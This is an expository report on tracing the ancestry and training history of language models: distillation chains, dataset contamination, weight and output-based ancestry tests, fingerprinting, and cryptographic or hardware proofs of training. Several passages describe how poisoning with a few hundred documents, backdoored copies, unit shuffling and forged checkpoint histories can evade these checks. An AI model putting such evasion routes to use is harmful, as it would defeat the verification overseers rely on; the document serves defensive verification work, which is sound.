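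Adhikesaven and colleagues note that some links of this kind may be to minor tools that a developer could reasonably leave out of a paper.

### The Claude model behind DR Tulu

The main text of DR Tulu's paper attributes its training data to OpenAI models. An appendix mentions that the data also includes recordings of the steps that ScholarQA, an Ai2 system for answering questions from scientific papers, took to produce its answers. ModSleuth followed that reference to ScholarQA's code and found that the system uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default.

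Claude Sonnet 3.7 probably wrote text for ScholarQA, and DR Tulu then trained on ScholarQA's recordings. A company that distilled from DR Tulu after reading only the main text of the DR Tulu paper would think its student had learned from OpenAI's models. It wouldn't know to test for Claude's habits or to read Anthropic's terms of use.

The link to Claude is inferred from a default setting in the code, and whoever made the recordings could have chosen a different model. The developer would have to ask Ai2 which model was used, but would at least know to ask. Ai2 built both DR Tulu and ScholarQA, so a link can be hard to see even when one organisation controls every step between two systems.

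### Datasets have ancestors too

Developers also build datasets from other datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) started with 83 popular post-training datasets. Language models read each dataset's documentation to find its sources, then did the same for those sources, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. The resulting graph has 430 datasets and 971 links. General-purpose datasets were 1.05 steps deep on average, coding datasets 2.12 and mathematics datasets 2.92.

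These links can carry test questions into training data without anyone noticing. The mathematics dataset Caco-1.3M doesn't list the Omni-MATH test among its sources, but it draws on two datasets that do. Li and colleagues found 1,672 of the test's 4,406 questions (38%) in Caco-1.3M. They also found 89 of 101 LiveCodeBench problems in the coding dataset DeepCoder-Preview. A teacher trained on DeepCoder-Preview could get an inflated score on LiveCodeBench, and its students might inherit some of the inflation.

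The contamination figures are stronger evidence than the graph, because Li and colleagues searched the data itself for exact copies of the questions. The figures are probably too low, since an exact search can't find reworded questions. But repeating the search requires the data. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, reading the documentation can't reveal a source that a dataset's creators have hidden.

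### How gaps compound

A chain of records is complete only if someone documented every hop. Suppose that each of eight hops has an 80% chance of being documented, independently of the others. The chance that the whole chain is documented is then

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. If the chance for each hop were 95%, the whole chain would be complete 66% of the time. For a 90% chance of a complete chain, each hop would need a 98.7% chance.

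These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The hops are also unlikely to be independent. A careful developer tends to document several hops well, which makes a fully documented chain more likely than 17% for the same average probability per hop. But eight hops is a minimum for Olmo 3, and a longer chain would be less likely to be fully documented.

ModSleuth records only the dependencies that developers have declared. Adhikesaven and colleagues warn that a model may therefore seem to have few or none because its developer disclosed little, and they advise caution when comparing Qwen3 with other models. If the billing company ranked its three candidates by their number of recorded ancestors, the closed model would probably rank best and the fully documented one worst. The company should instead compare the questions that each record leaves unanswered.

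### A sample record for Olmo 3

A useful teacher record would have separate fields for the ways other models and datasets can influence a teacher, and would show which fields nobody has filled in. The table does this for Olmo 3 32B Instruct, the same kind of model as the company's third candidate. The fields combine parts of the G7 list with the kinds of dependency that ModSleuth found, and most of the entries come from ModSleuth's findings.

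| Field | Entry | Still blank |
|---|---|---|
| Exact file | Olmo 3 32B Instruct, from Ai2 | Hash of the user's own copy |
| Starting weights | Ai2's Olmo 3 32B base model | – |
| Pretraining data | Dolma 3, which has complete and redacted versions | Whether today's public copy matches what the model read |
| Models that wrote or rewrote training text | Qwen3 models, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek models | Those models' own training data |
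| Models that judged answers | Qwen3 32B | How much its preferences affected the result |
| Tests that influenced training data | IFEval, a test of following instructions | Tests used by undeclared ancestors |
| Recorded ancestors | 409, up to eight hops away | Any that nobody declared |
| Evidence that the training happened as described | Ai2's reports, data and code | Independent proof |

The user can fill in the first blank by hashing their copy and comparing the result with the hash of Ai2's original file. A match would show that the copy is identical to the file Ai2 published.

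The blank for pretraining data is there because someone has already changed a related dataset. After Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a marker replaced the text of some scientific papers in the public dataset for reproducing it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends binding datasets to a model's record with hashes. With a hash from the time of training, a reader could at least tell that the data had changed.

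Some entries are also less certain than the table suggests. The Olmo 3 paper names Qwen3 32B as a judge, but the scripts that ModSleuth found use it to judge answers for a different branch of the family, RL-Zero. A full record would give the source of every entry, so readers could see which ones depend on a filename or a default setting.

No matter how open Ai2 is about its own work, it can't report how the models that generated training text were themselves trained, because only their developers have that information.

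The record would be especially useful to a developer that wanted a Qwen model as its student. Olmo 3 was trained on text that Qwen models wrote, but the developer might choose it as the teacher because it comes from a different family, which should reduce subliminal transfer. It isn't clear whether a trait could pass from one Qwen model to another through a teacher from a different family, and without the record the developer would have no reason to test for it.

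## Can a teacher's ancestry be inferred from the model itself?

A developer that has no records for a teacher, or doesn't trust them, can look for signs of ancestry in the model itself. The teacher's weights may descend from another model's, as Composer 2's descend from Kimi K2.5's. The teacher may also have been trained on another model's outputs. These two kinds of ancestry need different tests, because training on a model's text doesn't copy its weights. Olmo 3 was trained on text generated by Qwen models but started from Ai2's own weights, so a test for shared weights should show no relation between Olmo 3 and Qwen.

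Shared weights are a bigger concern for subliminal learning than an undisclosed teacher is. But an undisclosed teacher could have passed on habits that a student from any model family can imitate.

### Comparing the next word

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a descendant often continues a sentence the same way its parent does. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test based on this similarity. The tester only needs to be able to prompt the models.

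1. Write many short, random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".
2. Give the prompts to the model under test and to its suspected parent, and count how often both produce the same next token.
3. Repeat the comparison with control models, which have similar abilities to the suspected parent but aren't ancestors of the model under test.
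4. For each control, calculate a p-value. This is the probability that the suspected parent would lead the control by at least this much if it were really no more similar to the model under test.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons, and report descent only if the suspected parent beats every control.

The controls are needed because separately trained models also agree with each other. In one of the researchers' collections, the two most similar pretrained models gave the same token for 64% of prompts, so no fixed level of agreement proves that one model descends from another.

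Suppose a suspected parent matches the model under test on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and three controls match it on 310, 290 and 275. Against the closest control, the standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. The Holm–Bonferroni correction limits the overall chance of a false positive to 5% by setting stricter thresholds for smaller p-values. With three controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0167, the next at most 0.025 and the largest at most 0.05. All three pass easily. If the closest control had matched on 400 prompts instead, its p-value would be 0.18 and the tester couldn't report descent.

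Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face with up to four billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents they reported were correct (precision), and they found 80% to 90% of the true parents (recall).

In the more varied of the two benchmarks, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. A larger sample can reveal fainter similarities, some of which come from similar training data or purposes rather than common ancestry. A tiny p-value therefore shows only that the suspected parent is more similar to the teacher than the controls are, not that it is the parent.

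The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% in the benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied one. A developer testing a coding model should include other coding models as controls, or a shared skill could look like shared ancestry. If a control descends from the suspected parent without the developer's knowledge, it raises the baseline and hides a real relationship. The developer therefore needs to know something about the ancestry of its controls, which again depends on published records.

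### Comparing the weights

A tester who has both models' weights can run a stronger test. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and swapping two of them along with all their connections doesn't change the output. Random initialization and ordinary training also treat every position alike. So if two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 in one should be no more like unit 17 in the other than like any other unit. But the two units will usually still resemble each other if one model descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor.

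*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to compute a p-value. The simplest version shuffles one model's units 99 times and compares each shuffled copy with the other model. If the original order matches better than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1 in 100. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and measures how well the pairs follow the original order. Combining the results from every layer can give a far smaller p-value.

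The p-value is the probability that two models that started from separate random weights would match at least this well. It isn't the probability that the models are unrelated, and it doesn't show which one is the parent. Unrelated models usually give a large p-value, but a large p-value doesn't prove that two models are unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. The faster tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs, including pairs with Llemma, a mathematics model trained on another 750 billion tokens after branching off from Llama 2. Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, almost certainly descends from Llama 2 as well. When Zhu and colleagues compared it with Llama 2 70B, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to represent, while for Llama 3.1 70B it was 0.57.

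The researchers also compared the models' next-token probabilities, which were a poor guide to ancestry. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of some independently trained models did. This comparison lacked the controls that Nikolić and colleagues use, so it doesn't refute their test, but it is a good reason to compare weights instead when they are available.

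Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning, which would defeat these tests without changing the model's output. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a more robust version. It matches the two models' units twice, using two sets of internal values that a shuffle should reorder in the same way, and checks whether the two matchings agree. This version doesn't give exact p-values, but its results for 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be, and its results for every related pair were close to zero. It still worked after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch.

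The robust version can also compare models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues used the robust version to work out which ones. The billing company's open-weight teacher and its smaller student come from the same family, so the company could check whether the developer made the student by cutting down the teacher.

### Matching unusual mistakes

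If a teacher is behind an API, the developer can examine only its outputs, which depend on how the prompt is formatted. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) tested several existing methods for detecting related models on a mixture of base models, which received plain text, and chat models, which received the usual conversation markers. They measured the probability that a method would give a related pair a higher score than an unrelated one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the next-word test of Nikolić and colleagues, this probability was 0.556 on the mixture and 0.988 when every model received plain text.

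Stemma uses multiple-choice questions so that only the chosen option counts, not the wording of the answer. It looks for questions that the suspected parent gets wrong in a distinctive way, because capable models share correct answers. The parent has to choose the same wrong answer when the options change places and prefer it by a clear margin, and an unrelated model should rarely choose it.

In one example, the researchers selected 40 questions this way for Qwen2.5 7B. The chat version of the same model gave the matching answer to 39 of them, while the unrelated Qwen3 1.7B gave it to 10. With 40 random questions, the gap was much smaller, at 32 and 21.

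The full test covered 770 pairs of models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and 98 of the pairs were related. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs counted as matches, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs. Zhang and colleagues included some distilled models among the relatives, so a match doesn't necessarily mean that two models share weights. The method also requires the suspected parent's next-token scores, which makes it suitable for checking whether a closed model descends from an open one but not the reverse. Because the questions come from a public test, a developer trying to hide a model's origin could train it to answer them differently.

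### Looking for several ancestors at once

A model can have more than one ancestor, for example when someone fine-tunes a model that was already a fine-tuned version of another. A developer with a long list of candidates could test them one at a time, but the false positives would add up. If each of 50 unrelated candidates had an independent 5% chance of matching by accident, the chance of at least one false match would be

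1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test all the candidate ancestors together. They measure how much each candidate's outputs differ from the target's on a large set of prompts, and find the closest candidate. They then repeatedly shuffle each prompt's measurements among the candidates at random, to see how close the closest one would be by chance. If the actual closest candidate is significantly closer than that, they move it into the set of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. They stop when no remaining candidate passes, so a target with no ancestors among the candidates should get an empty set.

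In tests with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. The researchers also prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the probability that the set includes every true ancestor among the candidates reaches at least a level the user chooses, such as 95%. This guarantee doesn't cover ancestors missing from the candidate list, and in practice a listed ancestor has to be measurably closer to the target than the unrelated models are. The experiments used 100,000 prompts per model and no model larger than three billion parameters.

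### How common are true relatives?

How likely a positive result is to be correct depends on what share of the models a developer tests are related. Suppose a test detects 90% of related pairs and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones, which is close to Stemma's performance. The table shows what a developer could expect from 1,000 comparisons.

| True relatives among 1,000 | Relatives detected | False matches | Chance that a match is real |
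|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. If r is the share of true relatives, the last column is

0.90r / (0.90r + 0.01(1 − r))

About one in eight pairs in Stemma's benchmark were related, so most matches there were real. A developer that compared a teacher with 1,000 Hugging Face models, without suspecting any in particular, would be closer to the bottom row. The precision that Nikolić and colleagues report would also be lower in a pool with fewer related models.

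Other evidence can move a developer to a higher row of the table. Users had already spotted references to Kimi in Composer 2, so a match with Kimi K2.5 would have been convincing, while the same score for a model picked at random would only have justified a closer look. A much lower rate of false matches also makes a match more convincing. If the rate were one in a million, a match in the bottom row would be real 99.9% of the time, which is why the tiny p-values from weight comparisons are so persuasive.

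### Recognising a teacher by its grammar

Tests for shared weights can't show whose text a model learned from. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if one later trained on the other's outputs.

*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify which of five candidate teachers had been used to train students based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Comparing the wording of a student's text with each candidate's was almost useless. Choosing the candidate that best predicted a student's text was also unreliable, since Gemma sometimes predicted its own student's summaries less well than other models did.

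Classifying outputs by their grammar worked better. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and trained a simple classifier on the most common sequences of four parts of speech. It identified the right teacher for 51% to 71% of outputs, depending on the task, compared with 20% for random guessing. However, it could only choose among the five candidate teachers, so it would have been wrong every time if the real teacher had been a sixth model.

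### Comparing a student with its earlier self

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get much better results by using a checkpoint of the student from before the suspected distillation. They measure how well the student and the checkpoint predict each candidate's text. The candidate's score is

score = checkpoint's loss − student's loss

where each loss is an average per token. Suppose the loss on candidate A's text falls from 1.10 in the checkpoint to 0.80 in the student, while the loss on B's text falls from 0.65 to 0.60. The student finds B's text easier to predict, but so did the checkpoint. Training made much more difference to A's text, so A is the likelier teacher, with a score of 0.30 against 0.05. (These numbers are invented.)

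This method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers had trained, and from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek R1. For a small Qwen student, the right teacher ranked first after training on only 32 examples. Accuracy fell to 50% when the teacher had written in an unusual format that the tester didn't know about.

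The method also requires the teacher's full reasoning. Given only DeepSeek R1's final answers, the method never identified R1. A tester may therefore be unable to check a closed model whose reasoning is hidden. The need for an earlier checkpoint is another obstacle, because developers that publish their checkpoints, such as the makers of Apertus 1.5, also tend to publish their training data.

Rawat and colleagues applied the method to QwQ-32B, using an earlier preview version as the checkpoint. DeepSeek R1 ranked first among the candidate teachers on both sets of prompts. QwQ-32B and R1 both wrote training answers for Olmo 3, so if the finding is right, R1 influenced Olmo both directly and through QwQ. The researchers call this result preliminary because real models may have several teachers and the candidates may have learned from one another. One of them works at OpenAI, which has a commercial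 interest in detecting distillation.

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method for image classifiers and image generators. It detects a student's teacher when the student's weights are public and the teacher is available only through an API.

### When the teacher isn't on the list

In September 2026, Jang, Kim and colleagues introduced SCOUT in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. It needs neither weights nor an earlier checkpoint. SCOUT builds a profile of each candidate teacher from the patterns of three to five parts of speech in its answers, leaving out patterns that every candidate uses about equally, and measures how close the student's answers are to each profile. Some candidates have a style that is close to everyone's, so SCOUT compares the student's distance from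 a candidate with the other candidates' distances from it. If the closest candidate doesn't stand out clearly from the next, SCOUT doesn't identify a teacher.

The table compares the methods. The right-hand column gives the number of students for which each method still named a teacher after the researchers removed the real one from the list.

| Method and students | Candidates | Correct when it must choose | Detected when it may abstain | False match with the teacher removed |
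|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar classifier, GPT-2 students | 5 | 51–71% of outputs | – | – |
| Earlier checkpoint, researchers' own students | 4 | 19 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Earlier checkpoint, public students of R1 | 10 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| SCOUT, students trained on mathematics | 4 | – | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| SCOUT, students trained on conversation | 4 | – | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
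| SCOUT, later descendants of R1's students | 10 | 12 of 12 | – | – |

Finding no false matches among 19 students is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as 15%. The results also depend on using students of the teacher in question to set the threshold for a match. When Rawat and colleagues set it without them, false matches rose from none to five of 19. SCOUT still had no false matches under the same conditions, but its correct decisions in mathematics fell from 74 of 76 to 58 of 76.

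The last row covers models that other groups had trained further after distillation. SCOUT named R1 for all 12, on both mathematics and general conversation prompts. The checkpoint method also got all 12 right on mathematics, but it got none right on one set of conversation prompts and four on the other. All 12 models had the same teacher, though, so a method biased towards R1 would also have done well. The main evidence against such a bias is that SCOUT didn't name R1 for the two base models from which the 12 descend, but two is a small number. This part of the study also didn't test what happens when R1 isn't on the list.

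Jang and colleagues report that SCOUT's ability to identify the exact teacher also fell sharply when they added sibling models to the list of candidates. They found that later fine-tuning can erase the traces of an earlier teacher, so a model may have learned from one of the candidates even if SCOUT finds no match.

### Fingerprints that the teacher's owner plants

A teacher's owner can make detection easier by marking the teacher's text in advance. In an established method, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a list of "green" tokens at each step, which the teacher slightly favours. A student that trains on enough of this text learns a weak version of the same preference. The owner can then measure how often a suspected student chooses green tokens.

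Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a formula for the p-value of this test:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of contexts tested, γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, and g is the student's average probability of choosing a green token. If half the vocabulary is green and a student chooses green tokens 54% of the time over 2,000 contexts, p is about 0.0017. The test involves no list of candidates because it concerns only the owner's key.

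The improved method uses a stand-in for the unknown student. The teacher favours the green tokens to which the stand-in already gives high probability, since a student should learn those most easily. On school mathematics problems, this gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the older method at the same teacher accuracy. A p-value of 0.01 is useful evidence against a model the owner already suspects, but an owner who tested 100 unrelated models at that threshold could get about one false match.

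A developer choosing a teacher can't run this test without the owner's key. If the developer distils from a fingerprinted teacher, the student may acquire the fingerprint, and the developer is unlikely to detect it by reading the training text.

### What could the billing company find out?

The company has the weights of its open-weight candidate, so it could compare them with those of its chosen student and of popular base models. A match with the student would mean that subliminal transfer is more likely. If the weights matched a base model that the teacher's developer hadn't mentioned, the company would have another set of records to check and a reason to doubt the rest of the developer's account.

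The company could use Stemma or SCOUT on the closed candidate, but the error rates would be uncertain because the three studies that inferred descent from outputs tested nothing larger than 14 billion parameters, and a leading closed model is probably much larger. The company would also learn nothing about a parent or teacher that was closed and unavailable for comparison.

None of these tests reveals what was in a model's training data. Zhu and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, with different random initial weights and a different data order. After 18 billion tokens, the main weight tests gave p-values of 0.82 and 0.14, as they might for any unrelated pair. If that dataset had contained poisoned documents, both models would have trained on them, and the tests would still have given no evidence that the models were related.

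A match can also give false reassurance about tampering. A copy of Gemma with a backdoor still descends from Gemma, so an ancestry test would correctly report a match.

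## Can a training history be proved?

A backdoored copy of Gemma can pass an ancestry test, but a simple calculation on its file and the one Google published will show that they differ. That calculation supports only the weakest of four claims a developer might want proved about a teacher.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These are the published bytes | A matching hash | The published file may itself be corrupt |
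| This party signed them | A valid signature | The signer may be lying or mistaken about the file's history |
| This data and code produced these weights | A replay or proof of the training steps | Other data may also have played a part |
| The trainer used nothing undeclared | A complete record of every update, from known starting weights | The declared data may be harmful |

Anyone can check the first two claims in minutes if the developer has published a hash and a signature. Checking the other two depends on what the trainer recorded during training.

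### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A file's hash is a number that changes if anyone alters the file, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer signs a file by combining its hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but they have to know whose key it is.

A Merkle tree extends hashing to a large collection, such as the batches of a training set. The trainer hashes each batch, then hashes the results in pairs until one number, the root, remains. This example uses two-digit hashes because real ones are too long to print. A left hash a and a right hash b combine into the last two digits of 3a + 5b, a rule far too simple to be secure. Suppose four batches have the hashes 12, 47, 83 and 30.

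Left pair: 3 × 12 + 5 × 47 = 271, which gives 71

Right pair: 3 × 83 + 5 × 30 = 399, which gives 99

Root: 3 × 71 + 5 × 99 = 708, which gives 08

The trainer publishes only the root, 08. To prove later that the third batch was in the collection, the trainer reveals that batch and two hashes, 30 and 71. The verifier hashes the batch to get 83, combines 83 with 30 to get 99, and combines 71 with 99 to get 08. If the trainer had substituted a batch with the hash 84, the verifier would have got 23 instead. With a million batches, the trainer would need to reveal only 20 hashes besides the batch.

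The root is a commitment, which means it fixes the data without revealing it. The trainer can use it to prove that a batch is on their list, but not that they trained on that batch.

### Signed statements about training

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a file, tied to that exact file by its hash. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes attestations for the datasets, code, software versions, settings and logs behind a model. It uses two existing software security tools, in-toto to format the statements and Sigstore to sign them. A program checks each model before it enters a company's systems, and admits, quarantines or blocks it. In the paper's example, a team downloads a checkpoint with no known signer, in a format that can run code when it loads. The program quarantines the checkpoint and lists what is missing.

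The trainer chooses which facts to reveal. The verifier only has to hash a file and check a signature, so the method should work for a model of any size. Tan and colleagues present a design and a plan for evaluating it, but report no measurements.

Signatures would help against someone who takes over an abandoned Hugging Face account and uploads a different model, because that person wouldn't have the original owner's private key. But anyone who stole the key could sign anything. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out backdoors. Unlike an ordinary record, an attestation makes a particular party answerable for the claim.

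### Replaying parts of a training run

Repeating a training run to check a claim about it takes as much computation as the original run, and tiny differences in how processors round numbers mean the second run won't end with exactly the same weights. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check only a sample of the training steps. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) suggested committing to the training batches with a hash tree and letting the verifier choose which steps to inspect.

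In 2021 Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, which was meant to settle disputes about who owns a model. The trainer saves checkpoints along the way. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the first on the stated data, and measures how close the result comes to the second. In the later version that is now standard, the error is

error = distance from the reported checkpoint / average distance moved

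If the weights moved a distance of 10 between checkpoints and the replay ended 0.2 away from the reported weights, the error would be about 2%. The verifier accepts any error below a threshold that allows for rounding.

Other researchers soon found ways to cheat. A trainer can invent a history that ends at the right weights. The crudest way is to claim that the run started from those weights. A subtler way is to alter or reorder the training examples so that each update moves the weights towards a chosen target. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for inspecting large training runs, warns that a false record might even match the final weights exactly.

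*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets the harder goal of proof-of-training-data, which should hold even against a dishonest trainer with more computing power than the original run used. In the proposed scheme, a hash of the whole dataset determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data changes both, so a trainer can't pick an order to support a false account of the training.

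Choi and colleagues also found a test for fake checkpoints that takes little compute. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. A genuine checkpoint should therefore show its greatest advantage on the data it was trained on most recently. They detected fake checkpoints this way by testing only 1% of the data.

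This test can't detect secret additions, because the verifier doesn't know what text to try. Replaying the right part of the run did reveal them, even when the extra data was only 5% GitHub code, but the verifier has the compute to replay only a few segments. Choi and colleagues say that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and that their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors. Souly and colleagues poisoned a 13-billion-parameter model with just 250 documents, which as a share of the run was more than a thousand times smaller than that GitHub addition. A small direct edit to the weights could also escape detection.

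### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A trainer that won't show its data to a verifier could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a stated calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. The trainer commits to the data and weights, writes every operation in the training step as equations, and computes a short proof that all the equations hold. The training procedure stays public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, because the verifier has to know which calculation the proof covers.

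A short proof can cover a huge calculation because the verifier tests it with random numbers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe sumcheck, a common technique that reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the trainer must reply with a formula that fits the trainer's earlier answers. A trainer who started with a false total would almost certainly give an inconsistent reply before the end.

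Checking a proof takes the verifier seconds at most, but producing one takes the trainer far more work. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proofs for deep learning, for networks with about ten million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system that came after *zkDL*, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

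*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handled a model with 13 billion parameters by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which changes a small set of added weights. Xia and colleagues list its proving time as 122 to 249 seconds per step on one processor, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slower rate, proving a 1,000-step run would take 69 hours. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. Xia and colleagues list that model's size as not reported, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is a real improvement.

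These proofs are very hard to forge if the cryptography is sound. But they cover arithmetic on whole numbers, while training normally uses rounded decimals, so a trainer can't simply attach a proof to an ordinary run. A proof of LoRA fine-tuning also leaves the base model's own history unproved.

The name "proof of training" can also be misleading, because Liang and colleagues use it for a system that proves nothing about the training steps. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. The main calculations took 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model. This is a sound way to certify a test result while keeping the weights secret, but a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger.

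### Records made by hardware

The chips used to train a model could also record how it was trained. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that sees all the data going in and out. This processor could sign claims about a training run without revealing the data or the weights. Opening the enclosure would erase the signing key.

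A verifier would only have to check signatures, so this could take much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but nobody has built the full system or measured how much it would need. Xia and colleagues note that existing secure processors are fast but require trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the code that runs inside. The records would also cover only chips that have the device, so a trainer could do some of the work on other chips. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) add in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a secure computer can show where a program got its data, but not that the data was correct.

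Another approach is to record the traffic between ordinary machines. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests capturing evidence with taps on the network and checking random samples later. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), combine such taps with zero-knowledge proofs of selected steps. The trainer would commit to the data, starting weights and design before training, and store hashes of intermediate results along the way. They estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a working prototype is about three years away.

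Random checks are much less likely to catch fraud when few numbers are falsified. If a trainer falsified 1% of the numbers in one intermediate result, 4,605 random checks would miss the fraud with a probability of 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The same number of checks would miss it 63% of the time if the trainer falsified only 0.01% of the numbers.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system that records every update in a training run and repeats a random 1% of them. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters.

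1. Before each update, the system takes compact fingerprints of the weights and of the optimiser state (running totals that the training program keeps between updates). It also hashes the batch of data.
2. After the update, it takes the fingerprints again. They have to match the ones at the start of the next update, so the trainer can't slip in an extra update between the two.
3. A random number, which depends on everything recorded so far, then decides whether to repeat the update and compare the results. The trainer has already committed to an answer and can't cheat only on updates that will escape a check.
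4. The system signs each record and links it to the previous one, which makes it impossible to remove a record unnoticed.

The verifier gets this chain of records, the starting state and the finished weights, and checks the signatures, links and repeated updates without training anything. The trainer can keep its data and method private, and someone who already has a document can check whether its hash appears in the record.

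If a check always exposes a false update, a trainer who cheats on k updates escapes with a probability of 0.99ᵏ.

| Updates with undeclared data | Chance of escaping every check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 250 | 8% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research found sufficient for poisoning, but they spread the data evenly over the training run. An attacker would probably be caught after putting one poisoned document into each of 250 updates, but would almost certainly escape after putting all 250 into a single update. It isn't known whether documents concentrated in this way would poison a model as effectively as the scattered ones that Souly and colleagues used.

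The scheme's main weakness is that its signing program runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer can't extract its keys or alter it. They did not commission a professional security audit, but they asked a coding agent based on Kimi K3 to forge a certificate, and it failed after eight hours. That is weak evidence of security, because a company that wanted to certify a false history could spend months and employ specialists. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the disguise, but it would make the scheme somewhat slower.

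| Method | What the trainer reveals | What the verifier does | Measured cost to the trainer | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation | Facts of its choice | Hashes a file and checks a signature | None reported | None |
| Proof-of-training-data | Data, code and checkpoints | Tests samples and replays some segments | Small; the verifier's basic tests take 1.3% of training compute | 1 billion parameters |
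| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA | The procedure | Checks a short proof | About 1,000 times the training step | 13 billion |
| Sealed hardware | Signed summary claims | Checks signatures | None (proposal) | None |
| Training Witnesses | Chain of records and starting state | Checks the chain | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion |

Training Witnesses is the only one of these methods tested on the fourth claim at a scale of billions of parameters, but its largest model had one-sixteenth as many parameters as the student the billing company plans to train.

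### Why it is harder to prove that something was left out

Opening one branch of a Merkle tree and repeating one update is enough to prove that a trainer used a particular batch. Proving that the trainer never used a particular document requires accounting for every update, because the trainer could have used the document in any update whose record is missing.

A training record may also omit how the starting weights were produced. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to manage training data, gives the example of a developer that trains first on a private collection and then on the trust's data. A record that begins at the second stage can be accurate and still hide the first. Choi and colleagues prevent this for pretraining by generating the starting weights from a public formula. Liu and Sharma don't rule it out, because they want their system to cover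 fine-tuning too, and they assume that a verifier who has the starting weights would notice anything hidden in them. That assumption is optimistic, since a backdoor is no easier to see in a base model's weights than in a finished teacher's.

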